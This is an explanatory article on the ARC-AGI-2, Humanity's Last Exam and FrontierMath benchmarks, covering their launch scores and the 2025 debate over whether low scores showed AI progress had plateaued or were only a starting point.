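# Hard benchmarks that 2025 frontier models failed: ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

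## The three tests and how models scored when they appeared

ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are three benchmarks that appeared between November 2024 and July 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. The makers of these three wanted tasks beyond the reach of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. On first testing, nearly all of those models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. People then cited the low scores as evidence in an argument over whether AI progress had stalled.

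### Why the older tests wore out

For several years the standard measure of a language model's knowledge was MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large set of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects. By the start of 2025 the leading models answered more than 90% of them correctly. Scores were also near the maximum on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, attributes the move to harder tests to the saturation of these three. Models were also improving quickly on newer tests such as GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, where scores rose by 48.9 percentage points in about a year.

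Saturation is the point at which top models score so near a test's ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a measurement. They take the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, and divide the gap between them by the error to expect from a test with only $n$ questions:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE},\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

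(The formula uses $\sqrt{n}$ where a textbook would use $n$, to keep very large tests from dominating the comparison.) An index $S$ near 1 means the gap among the leading models is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

A high index alone does not make a test saturated, because five models can also have similarly low scores. Akhtar and colleagues therefore also require the leading models to score close to the test's ceiling, and they call similar scores that don't meet this condition "stagnation." They admit that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice, since nobody knows exactly where a given test's ceiling lies.

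### ARC-AGI-2

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 as a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format. Each task shows usually two to five pairs of grids, and each grid has up to 30 by 30 cells in as many as ten colors. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from these examples and apply it to a new grid.

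The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes several tasks from the new version. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed rectangle, rescale the colored objects, and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the solver must stack shapes on the left or right side of the grid, depending on the color of each shape's outline. These tasks require counting, a sense of symmetry, and the idea that objects persist, but no language or factual knowledge.

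Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best scores on the old version still hovered around 34%. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. The o3 system is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before answering. Such models rely heavily on test-time compute, the computing power used while a model works on a question rather than during training. Chollet's puzzles were also vulnerable to an older method, brute force. Entrants to a 2020 contest together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by having a computer search through candidate programs.

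The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the puzzles, released ARC-AGI-2 as the replacement on March 24, 2025. In the launch post, ARC Prize (2025) contrasted it with tests of expert knowledge, since its tasks were meant to be fairly easy for people and hard for machines. The new puzzles combine several interacting rules or make a rule depend on context, both of which reasoning models had handled badly. The foundation offered $1 million in prizes, most of it for the first team to reach 85% within tight limits on computing.

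A solver gets two attempts at each task, and a grid counts only if every cell is right. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. One set is public, and another is kept private so that nobody can train a model on it. ARC Prize calls the third set "semi-private". Only model providers see it, because testing a company's model over the internet means sending the company the tasks. The published scores of commercial models come from this set, and ARC Prize lists the cost per task next to each score.

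When ARC-AGI-2 launched, GPT-4.5, a large model that answers without first reasoning at length, scored 0.0%, and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.3%. ARC Prize estimated from partial results that the o3 preview would score about 4% in the cheaper setting that had reached 76% on the old puzzles. When OpenAI released o3 to the public, its medium setting scored 3.0%. People did far better. The average member of the human panel solved 60% of tasks according to the launch post and 66% according to the later paper, and each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

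The scores for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, suggest that the other models' figures may also be unreliable. The launch post lists it at 0.0% on its high setting, while *ARC-AGI-2*, published two months later, lists it at 3.0%. By the paper's rule of thumb, any score under 5% is probably noise.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam requires a great deal of specialist knowledge, unlike the grid puzzles. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released it in January 2025 to replace MMLU, which no longer served its purpose. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, with a $500,000 prize pool to attract submissions. The team used adversarial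 filtering, which means keeping a question only if current AI models fail it.

One published question from Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone in the tail of hummingbirds. Another gives a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks for every syllable that ends in a consonant sound, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short, exact answer. Some questions (14%) include an image.

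The model under test gives its reasoning, a final answer, and its confidence from 0 to 100%. A second model, o3-mini, then marks the answer against the stored solution, accepting equivalent forms such as a fraction for a decimal. Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, says the makers settled on a final 2,500 questions on April 3, 2025, after removing errors that readers had reported and questions that a web search could answer. Scores hardly changed between the January version and the final one.

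The exam's makers published all 2,500 questions and kept a separate private set to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones. As of August 2025, the leaderboard showed no results from the private set. The missing results matter little for the launch scores, because those models came out before the questions did, but the developers of every later model could have read the exam.

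On the final set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, 8.0%. Two other reasoning models took only the text questions because they could not read images. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini, on its high setting, 13.4%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors published in *Nature*, gives no human score in its main text. It also describes the exam more modestly than the preprint, which introduced it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind." The *Nature* abstract drops the word "final," and the article mostly uses the initials HLE.

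The confidence figures gave the exam a second result, the calibration error. A well-calibrated model is right about half the time when it claims 50% confidence, and nine times in ten when it claims 90%. To measure how far a model departs from this, one sorts its $N$ answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the squared gaps:

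$$\text{calibration error}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b)^2}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. A model that claimed 90% confidence on every question and got 8% of them right would have an error of 82 points. The error was 83 points for o1 and 89 for GPT-4o, and the lowest among the launch models was DeepSeek-R1's 73. So the models were wrong on roughly nine questions in ten while reporting high confidence. Phan and colleagues read this as a sign of confabulation, the fluent invention of false answers. The filter probably makes the error higher than it would be on ordinary questions, because a set built from models' mistakes will include many that they made with full confidence. Still, the filter didn't force the models to claim certainty, and they could have answered "I don't know."

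### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath on November 8, 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) gives much the same reason for building the test as the makers of the other tests gave: models already scored above 90% on the popular math benchmarks. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. The original problems range from undergraduate level (Tier 1) through graduate level (Tier 2) to research level (Tier 3).

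According to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, found by April 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the existing FrontierMath problems. To create a harder fourth tier, Epoch invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day retreat, each with a problem from their own research, to work on versions that the models of the day would be unable to solve. Tier 4 initially had 50 research-level problems, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says can take experts weeks to solve.

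One of the public samples from the original set defines a sequence of integers in which each term is calculated from earlier ones. The solver must find a prime number $p$ that makes the sequence continuous in the $p$-adic sense, in which two integers count as close when a high power of $p$ divides their difference. Finding the prime takes a good deal of theory, but the answer is a single number that a computer can check. The designers wanted the answer to every problem to be a large number or some other definite mathematical object, with less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly.

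Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model answers by submitting a short Python function that takes no input and returns the solution within 30 seconds. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The model can run Python code while it works. In November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on the model's text tenfold, to a million tokens (word fragments), because models were exceeding the old limit more and more often.

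FrontierMath asks for numerical answers, which are easier to check than proofs. However, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a former International Mathematical Olympiad medalist, argues that such problems tend to reward careful calculation more than the ideas that proofs require. It also argues that outsiders have little idea what a score of 30% or 60% would mean because they cannot see the problems.

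Epoch deliberately kept most of the problems secret. It published 12 of the 350 problems in the first full version and scored models on the other 338 (290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected edition of June 12, 2026, called v2, with 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Scores on v2 are not directly comparable with scores on the original, v1. All the launch scores are from v1 or its forerunners.

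OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath. It commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, and later supported Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the company has access under v1 to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, plus 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. No other developer has such access. Epoch holds back the remaining problems and solutions, which lets it check whether OpenAI's models do better on problems the company has seen.

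Another LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that neither party had publicly mentioned the funding before December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3, and that many of the people writing problems had not known about it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that Epoch should have told contributors more. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly, but did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* adds that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training its models on the problems. A verbal agreement is weak protection for a test that people were citing as independent, but it has little bearing on the first results, because OpenAI's models failed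 along with everyone else's.

Epoch tested six models for the FrontierMath announcement, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. When Tier 4 appeared, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported scores of 6.3% for o4-mini (three of 48 problems) and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1.

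In early 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved 32% of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's own run of the model gave 11%. The harness may partly explain the difference. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets its prompts, tools, memory and limits. A simple harness gives the model one prompt and takes one answer, while others include a refinement loop, in which the model proposes an answer, then repeatedly checks and revises it. Epoch suggested that OpenAI had used a stronger harness or more test-time compute, or had tested on a different subset of problems, but could not confirm this.

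### The launch scores side by side

The table gives only first results. The human figure for FrontierMath comes from a contest in which teams of four or five people, a mix of strong undergraduates and subject experts, worked on 23 of the problems (Epoch AI, *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*).

| Test | First scores | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, original set | November 2024 | Six models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview: none above 2% | 19% (average team, 23 problems) |
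| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | GPT-4o 2.7%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%; o1 8.0% | None reported |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March to May 2025 | GPT-4.5 0.0%; DeepSeek-R1 0.3%; o3 (medium) 3.0% | 60% to 66% (average test-taker) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 0%; o4-mini 6.3% | None reported |

ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the three tests on which ordinary people clearly beat the models. A team of talented mathematicians with internet access missed four in five FrontierMath problems, and no single person could expect to do well across the dozens of fields in Humanity's Last Exam. A 3% score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore means that a model did clearly worse than ordinary people, while the same score on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't necessarily mean that.

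All of these scores also suffer from a floor effect, because a test cannot show differences in ability when scores are near zero. In the May 2025 results for ARC-AGI-2, the top five systems scored between 1.6% and 3.0%, on a set where one task is worth 0.8 points. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues comes out at about 0.95 for these scores, well inside their band for "very high" saturation, even though 97% of the test was unsolved. They call this stagnation, a term that describes how similar the top scores are but doesn't explain why. The models might have reached a real limit, or they might have been improving at a level too low for the test to measure.

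Skeptics cited the low scores as a sign that AI progress had stalled. Others saw them as a normal starting point for tests written to be too hard for existing models. Launch scores alone fit either account, so judging between them requires looking at why the models scored as they did and how later scores changed.

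## The case that the low scores showed a plateau

The claim that AI had stalled spread quickly in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had likened the model to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Some people expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as an autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than humans. Gary Marcus wrote in *GPT-5* that 3,000 disappointed users successfully petitioned for the return of an older model. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% in an hour.

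Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had argued since 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. Now even some of his usual opponents conceded that he had been right. The press soon took up the idea. Wilkins wrote in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI* that progress was slowing to a crawl and that the technology wasn't really getting better.

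Articles like this one often ran three claims together:

- Current models are not AGI.
- Scaling has run out, meaning that more data and computing power will not turn today's models into AGI.
- Progress has stopped, or nearly so.

Each claim needs different evidence. One task that any AGI could do and a model can't is enough to show that the model is not AGI. Showing that scaling has run out requires comparing models that used different amounts of computing power. Showing that progress has stopped requires scores from at least two dates, and a newly released test has scores from only one.

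### The argument from ARC-AGI-2

Skeptics relied mostly on ARC-AGI-2, because people need so little preparation for it. Bouchard (2025) made this case in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, posted on May 1, 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where users often debate how soon AGI will arrive. The grid puzzles require no schooling, and the people who solved one in ARC Prize's trials took a median of 2.2 minutes. They had to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, which people also do constantly outside the test. On this view, a model that can't do this lacks something basic, even if it does well on a law exam.

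ARC Prize uses the same idea to define AGI, which it says will exist once nobody can find tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. By that definition, one test made up of such tasks is enough to show that a model isn't AGI.

The human results are a little weaker than the skeptics suggest. ARC Prize listed a "human panel" at 100% because each task was solved by at least two of the more than 400 participants, but the participants' average was 60%. In the discussion under Bouchard's post, Greg Colbourn objected that the 100% figure compares a single model with the combined work of 400 people. Another commenter, David Mathers, who has an Oxford doctorate, couldn't solve a sample puzzle in a few minutes. Still, o3's score of 3% is far below even the 60% average.

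The next argument concerns computing power. According to ARC Prize's web page for the test, *ARC-AGI-2*, language models grew 50,000-fold over five years while scores on the old puzzles hardly moved. The paper's lower figure of 10,000-fold covers a shorter period. The large model GPT-4.5 solved 10.3% of the old puzzles and none of the new ones. Skeptics concluded that scaling was not giving models whatever people use to solve the puzzles.

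ARC-AGI-1 supports this conclusion better than ARC-AGI-2 does. Models that didn't reason before answering all scored about zero on ARC-AGI-2, which would have hidden any benefit from size. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-4.5 scored 10.3%, compared with 64% for the average person. That score is high enough to be a usable measurement, but low for a model that used so much computing power.

Reasoning models were harder for skeptics to explain, since the o3 preview had reached 76% on the old puzzles. ARC Prize credited it with going from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence, the ability to adapt to problems one hasn't seen before. But on the new puzzles, extra thinking time seemed to bring poor returns. ARC Prize estimated that o3's high setting might reach 15% to 20% on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of thousands of dollars per task. Its web page said that "log-linear scaling" would not be enough to beat the test. Under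 log-linear scaling, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points:

$$\text{score}=a+b\,\log_{10}(\text{cost per task})$$

Suppose the cheaper setting costs $200 per puzzle and the high one $20,000, as on the old puzzles. A rise from 4% to 20% is then 16 points for two tenfold increases in cost, so $b$ is 8. At that rate, reaching the average person's 60% would take five more tenfold increases, or about $2 billion per puzzle.

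This calculation holds only if nobody finds a cheaper way to get the same score. On its page, ARC Prize called for new algorithms or new kinds of system to bring the cost down. Costs did fall, and by December 2025 ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per task. The poor returns of spring 2025 were therefore good evidence against simply running the same models for longer, but weak evidence about how the next models would perform.

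The same models scored above 90% on older exams, but skeptics suspected that much of this performance came from memorized material or from skill that extended only to problems close to the training data. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, pointed out that companies kept demonstrating reasoning models on math and coding, where he argued that developers can generate huge amounts of training data with verified answers. He doubted that the approach would work as well on the open-ended problems of ordinary life.

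In August Marcus connected this to distribution shift, a difference between the examples a model learned from and the cases it is later given. He cited a new study from Arizona State University, whose abstract described step-by-step reasoning as "a brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training distribution. Marcus had described a similar weakness in the neural networks of 1998, and he took the study as confirmation that newer techniques had not removed it.

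Comparing the two sets of grid puzzles is a fairer test of this idea than comparing the puzzles with a law exam, because the two sets share a format and people find them about equally hard, with average scores of 64% and 60%. The o3 preview's estimated score fell from 76% to 4%. This fits the view that the model had learned methods for the old puzzles that didn't carry over to the new ones. However, ARC Prize had studied the weaknesses of reasoning models and designed new tasks around them, which would also have produced a steep drop.

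### What each author claimed

ARC Prize reported its broadest set of results on June 5, 2025. In ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, the foundation found "common and complete failure on ARC-AGI-2" and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. It took the uniformly poor scores as a strong sign that all the leading reasoning models shared the same limitations. Spending more didn't reliably help. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 4.9% at $7.55 per task, while the ordinary o3 on its high setting scored 6.5% at $0.83. (The difference in score amounts to only two puzzles out of 120.)

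"Complete failure" was a strong phrase for these results. Claude Opus 4 led the table with 8.6%, or about ten puzzles. The best score in the May paper had been 3.0%. The top four scores were all far below the human average, but above the 5% that the paper treated as probable noise.

ARC Prize did not say that progress had stopped. In the same post, it called the o3 preview's result on the old puzzles a breakthrough and said the result had ended the pursuit of AGI through larger training runs alone. It objected to a newer belief, that more test-time compute would be enough to reach AGI. It thought the most promising ideas combined deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. Program synthesis can generalize from very few examples but has trouble finding long programs. Deep learning can guide the search but needs a lot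 of data. ARC Prize counted o3 among the systems that combined the two, so it saw the field as already moving in the right direction.

Marcus, too, mainly criticized scaling. In February, before ARC-AGI-2 existed, he cited Grok 3 as evidence. Elon Musk's company xAI had trained it with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, but it still couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle. Marcus accepted that test-time compute would help for a while on some kinds of problems. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he described reasoning models as the latest attempt to rescue language models from their inherent limitations.

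Marcus first cited ARC-AGI-2 in his argument on the day GPT-5 came out. He noted in *GPT-5 hot take* that the new model scored below Grok 4 on the puzzles, and that OpenAI had left this comparison out of its presentation. He also credited GPT-5 with "good progress on many fronts." In a longer post a few days later, he repeated the comparison, called GPT-5 barely better than Grok 4, and explained what he meant by a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." He wanted the field to try neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and a model of the world.

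The comparison with Grok 4 was a fair point against OpenAI, which had presented GPT-5 as a major advance, but it is weak evidence of a plateau across the field. Grok 4 was only a month old, so GPT-5's lower score showed that OpenAI trailed a rival, not that both companies had stopped improving. Marcus's broader complaint, that each new model failed in the same ways as the last, rested on examples from chess, image generation and reading rather than the puzzle scores.

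Bouchard called o3's 3% "clear evidence" that leading models had far less general intelligence than people. The post was partly a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had declared that o3 was AGI. Bouchard argued that failing the test showed a model was not AGI, but that passing it wouldn't prove a model was. Bouchard also wrote that models were "somewhat better" than two years earlier and would probably be only somewhat better again in two more, but described this as an informal judgment based on casual observation.

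Bouchard also wrote that o4-mini couldn't play hangman. In Bouchard's two games, the model indicated that "butterfly" has no B and rejected every vowel in a word that turned out to be "schmaltziness." Ben West, a commenter, tried the game in both roles and found that it worked. Such claims are hard to settle when a model succeeds only some of the time, because the answer depends on how reliable one expects it to be. A benchmark with fixed rules avoids that problem, which is one reason ARC-AGI-2 was more useful to the skeptics than their anecdotes.

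On August 11 the AI scholar Michael Rovatsos was more cautious in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*. GPT-5's main technical novelty seemed to be a router, a component that decides which model should answer a question and how much effort to spend on it. Rovatsos thought this might be an admission that language models couldn't improve much further toward AGI. If so, it would vindicate the scientists who had called for a different design.

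Wilkins made the strongest claim of the group with the least support. Wilkins cited a survey of 475 AI researchers who thought AGI a "very unlikely" result of the current approach, but the survey recorded opinions about where the approach leads and did not measure how fast it is progressing. Wilkins also quoted Rovatsos on the possible end of ever more complicated models that nobody can understand. In the original essay, Rovatsos was describing a return to designs that people can control, and saw this as an opportunity.

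| Author | Models are not AGI | Scaling has run out | Progress has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, March to June 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bouchard, May 2025 | Yes | Not discussed | No, but slow |
| Marcus, February to August 2025 | Yes | Yes | On some abilities only |
| University of Edinburgh (Rovatsos), August 2025 | Yes | Possibly | Raised as a question |
| Wilkins, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, or nearly |

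### The smaller part of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

The other two tests suited this argument badly, since most people would fail them too. Skeptics did use them, but in different ways.

Rovatsos's University of Edinburgh essay makes the clearest use of Humanity's Last Exam. It listed GPT-5's inability to score above 42% on the exam among the model's limitations, slightly below the 44% that xAI's Grok 4 had reportedly achieved. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the best model in the exam's first results had scored 13.4% only months before. The two models' ranking also depends on how the test is run. A leaderboard quoted in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) put GPT-5 at 25.3% and Grok 4 at 24.5%.

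In that article, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter wrote that low launch scores "were the point," given the adversarial filtering, and did not treat them as a sign of a plateau. They disputed the belief that rising scores bring AI closer to human intelligence. They argued that developers were in effect cramming for the exam, and that a higher score meant only that a model had become better at questions of that kind.

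On FrontierMath, the skeptics mostly attacked a high score, the roughly 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024. After OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became widely known, Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). He wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* was friendlier but also discounted the score. Its author was at first "really freaked out" by the 25%, but later decided that observers had read too much into it.

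In April 2025, Marcus extended the complaint to the old grid puzzles in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*. He reported that ARC Prize had spent more than $50,000 trying to test the released o3 on its high setting and had received answers to fewer than half the tasks. The best stable result was 56%, from the medium setting, compared with 75% in OpenAI's demonstration. OpenAI had said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had demonstrated, which accounts for at least part of the gap. In June, ARC Prize managed to test the high setting and recorded 60.8%.

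These complaints had some basis, particularly those about OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems. But if a skeptic counts low scores as evidence of missing ability and high scores as evidence of cramming, no score could count against the theory. Bouchard avoided this problem in May 2025 by naming a test in advance and telling readers to follow its scores.

### The predictions and what their authors wrote later

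Bouchard told readers to watch the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard over the coming years, as the best benchmark of progress toward AGI that the author knew of. Bouchard added in a footnote that a top score still below 60% on January 1, 2026 would not be surprising. Bouchard also suspected that the deadline for at least one prominent forecast of imminent AGI would pass before anyone solved the test, and gave Musk's forecast of AGI by the end of 2025 as an example.

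Both expectations held. When Colbourn returned to the discussion on January 6, 2026, the top score was 54%, and Musk's deadline had passed without AGI. But the top score had been 3% eight months earlier, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the model scored above 90% in July 2026. Progress was fast by the measure Bouchard had recommended. The post's expectation that models would be only "somewhat better" in two years covers the period to May 2027, but it already looks wrong for this test.

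Bouchard replied to Colbourn, pointing out that the footnote had been correct by six points and that 60% had been a lenient standard, since the human panel's figure was 100%. Bouchard now had doubts about benchmarks in general, and quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had written that companies train their models on material very close to the test questions. Bouchard didn't know whether any company had done this with ARC-AGI-2. Bouchard proposed judging AI by whether it raises productivity and profits in real work, a test that would be very difficult to game. That may well be a better measure than the one recommended in the original post, but it is a different one.

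ARC Prize's main prediction was that AGI, and good scores on ARC-AGI-2, would require new ideas. It still held that view in December 2025, when it reported "material progress" on the puzzles. The prediction is hard to judge because ARC Prize had already classed o3's way of reasoning as a new idea, so an improved version of the same method could count as confirmation or as more scaling.

Marcus made fewer firm claims about the tests. In his February article he told investors to expect a major correction, possibly soon, and on the day of GPT-5's release he wrote that AGI in 2027 seemed "more and more remote by the day." His later writing focuses more on money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published that November, he argues that training costs keep rising while competition holds prices down, and that language models remain too unreliable to give most customers a return.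 He concedes that "there is an argument that things are improving," but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

Other researchers have continued to argue that scaling has run out. TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025) reported this view from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2025, shortly after Google's Gemini 3 had achieved strong results. Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) found the same view in a Stanford study of the field in November 2026. By then, models were solving more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, so the benchmark could no longer support the claim.

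## The case that the low scores were a starting point

People who read the low 2025 scores as a starting point first pointed out that the first scores on a new test can't show a plateau, because they measure performance at only one point in time. A model that scores 3% today might have a successor that scores 50% next year, or its successors might never improve. They added that test makers want low first scores, and that models had soon mastered several earlier tests that once looked just as hopeless.

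"Humanity's Last Exam," by Phan and colleagues, takes this view of its own low scores, calling them "partially by design" because of the adversarial filtering. It also warns against reading much into small changes near zero. If the best model starts at 60%, a test can measure only 40 more points of improvement, so a test meant to last has to start with low scores.

### How steady progress can look flat

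Scores can stay near zero for years while models improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a formula from educational testing to place models on a single scale of ability across several math tests, FrontierMath among them. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose all the questions are equally difficult, with $a_j=1$, and the best model starts six units below that difficulty and gains two units a year. Its yearly scores will be 0.2%, 1.8%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The first two scores look like failure and the fourth looks like a breakthrough, even though ability grows by the same amount every year.

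The formula doesn't prove that models were improving in 2025 without their scores rising, because scores would also have stayed near zero if ability had stopped rising. Later scores on the same test can settle whether models were improving, and scores from the same period on tests that models could already partly do can help.

Commenters on the forums where skeptics posted made looser versions of this argument. One suggested in spring 2025 that models hadn't yet learned how to solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that scores might jump within a generation or two of models, as they had on many other benchmarks. Another wrote that models had always been unable to do some things, so a skeptic had to explain why the latest obstacles differed from those that models had already overcome. Skeptics had a reasonable answer for the grid puzzles, since larger and larger models had failed the first version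 for years.

### The record of ARC-AGI-1

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to zero, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. That is a gain of 1.25 points a year, which would have put a score of 85% another 64 years away. About seven months after GPT-4o came out, the o3 preview scored 75.7% using six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% using 1,024. (In December 2025 ARC Prize repriced these runs at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, well below its earlier estimates.)

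This record supports both sides. For four years skeptics were right that larger models of the same kind weren't solving the puzzles, and ARC Prize wrote after the leap that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced it. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searches through many possible lines of reasoning while a second model judges them. GPT-4.5, which came out two months later without this kind of reasoning, scored only 10.3%. This suggests that most of the leap came from the new method, rather than from steady improvement that the test had been too hard to detect.

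However, four years of flat scores were a very poor guide to the fifth, because nothing in them indicated that the new method was coming.

Practice may explain part of the jump. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The flat scores in earlier years were also only those of language models. By the end of 2024, a large combination of contest entries, each using little computing power, could solve 81% of the private puzzles.

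Epoch AI later looked for a similar break in broader data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the measures showed a clear speedup. The best fit across them was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on tasks that allow only five attempts at submitting working code, showed no speedup. The three that sped up draw mostly on math and programming, where a computer can easily check answers, so progress may not have sped up in other areas.

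ARC Prize had also expected the next version's puzzles to be hard for models again. In the post announcing o3's breakthrough result, three months before ARC-AGI-2 launched, it estimated that o3 might score under 30% on the new test even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored far below 30%, and the average person scored far below 95%. ARC-AGI-1 gave little guidance on how long the new puzzles would stay hard.

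### How long other tests lasted

The closest parallel to the 2025 argument is MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported that language models solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of them. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 of 20 sample problems, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

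Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to reach 40%. They assumed log-linear scaling, the same pattern that ARC Prize later said would not be enough to beat ARC-AGI-2. Enlarging GPT-2 from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters had raised its score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% takes 26 more tenfold increases:

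$$1.5\times10^{9}\times10^{26}\approx10^{35}$$

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored only 5.2% on MATH, though it did not get the extra math training that the GPT-2 models received. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that scaling was not solving the benchmark and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

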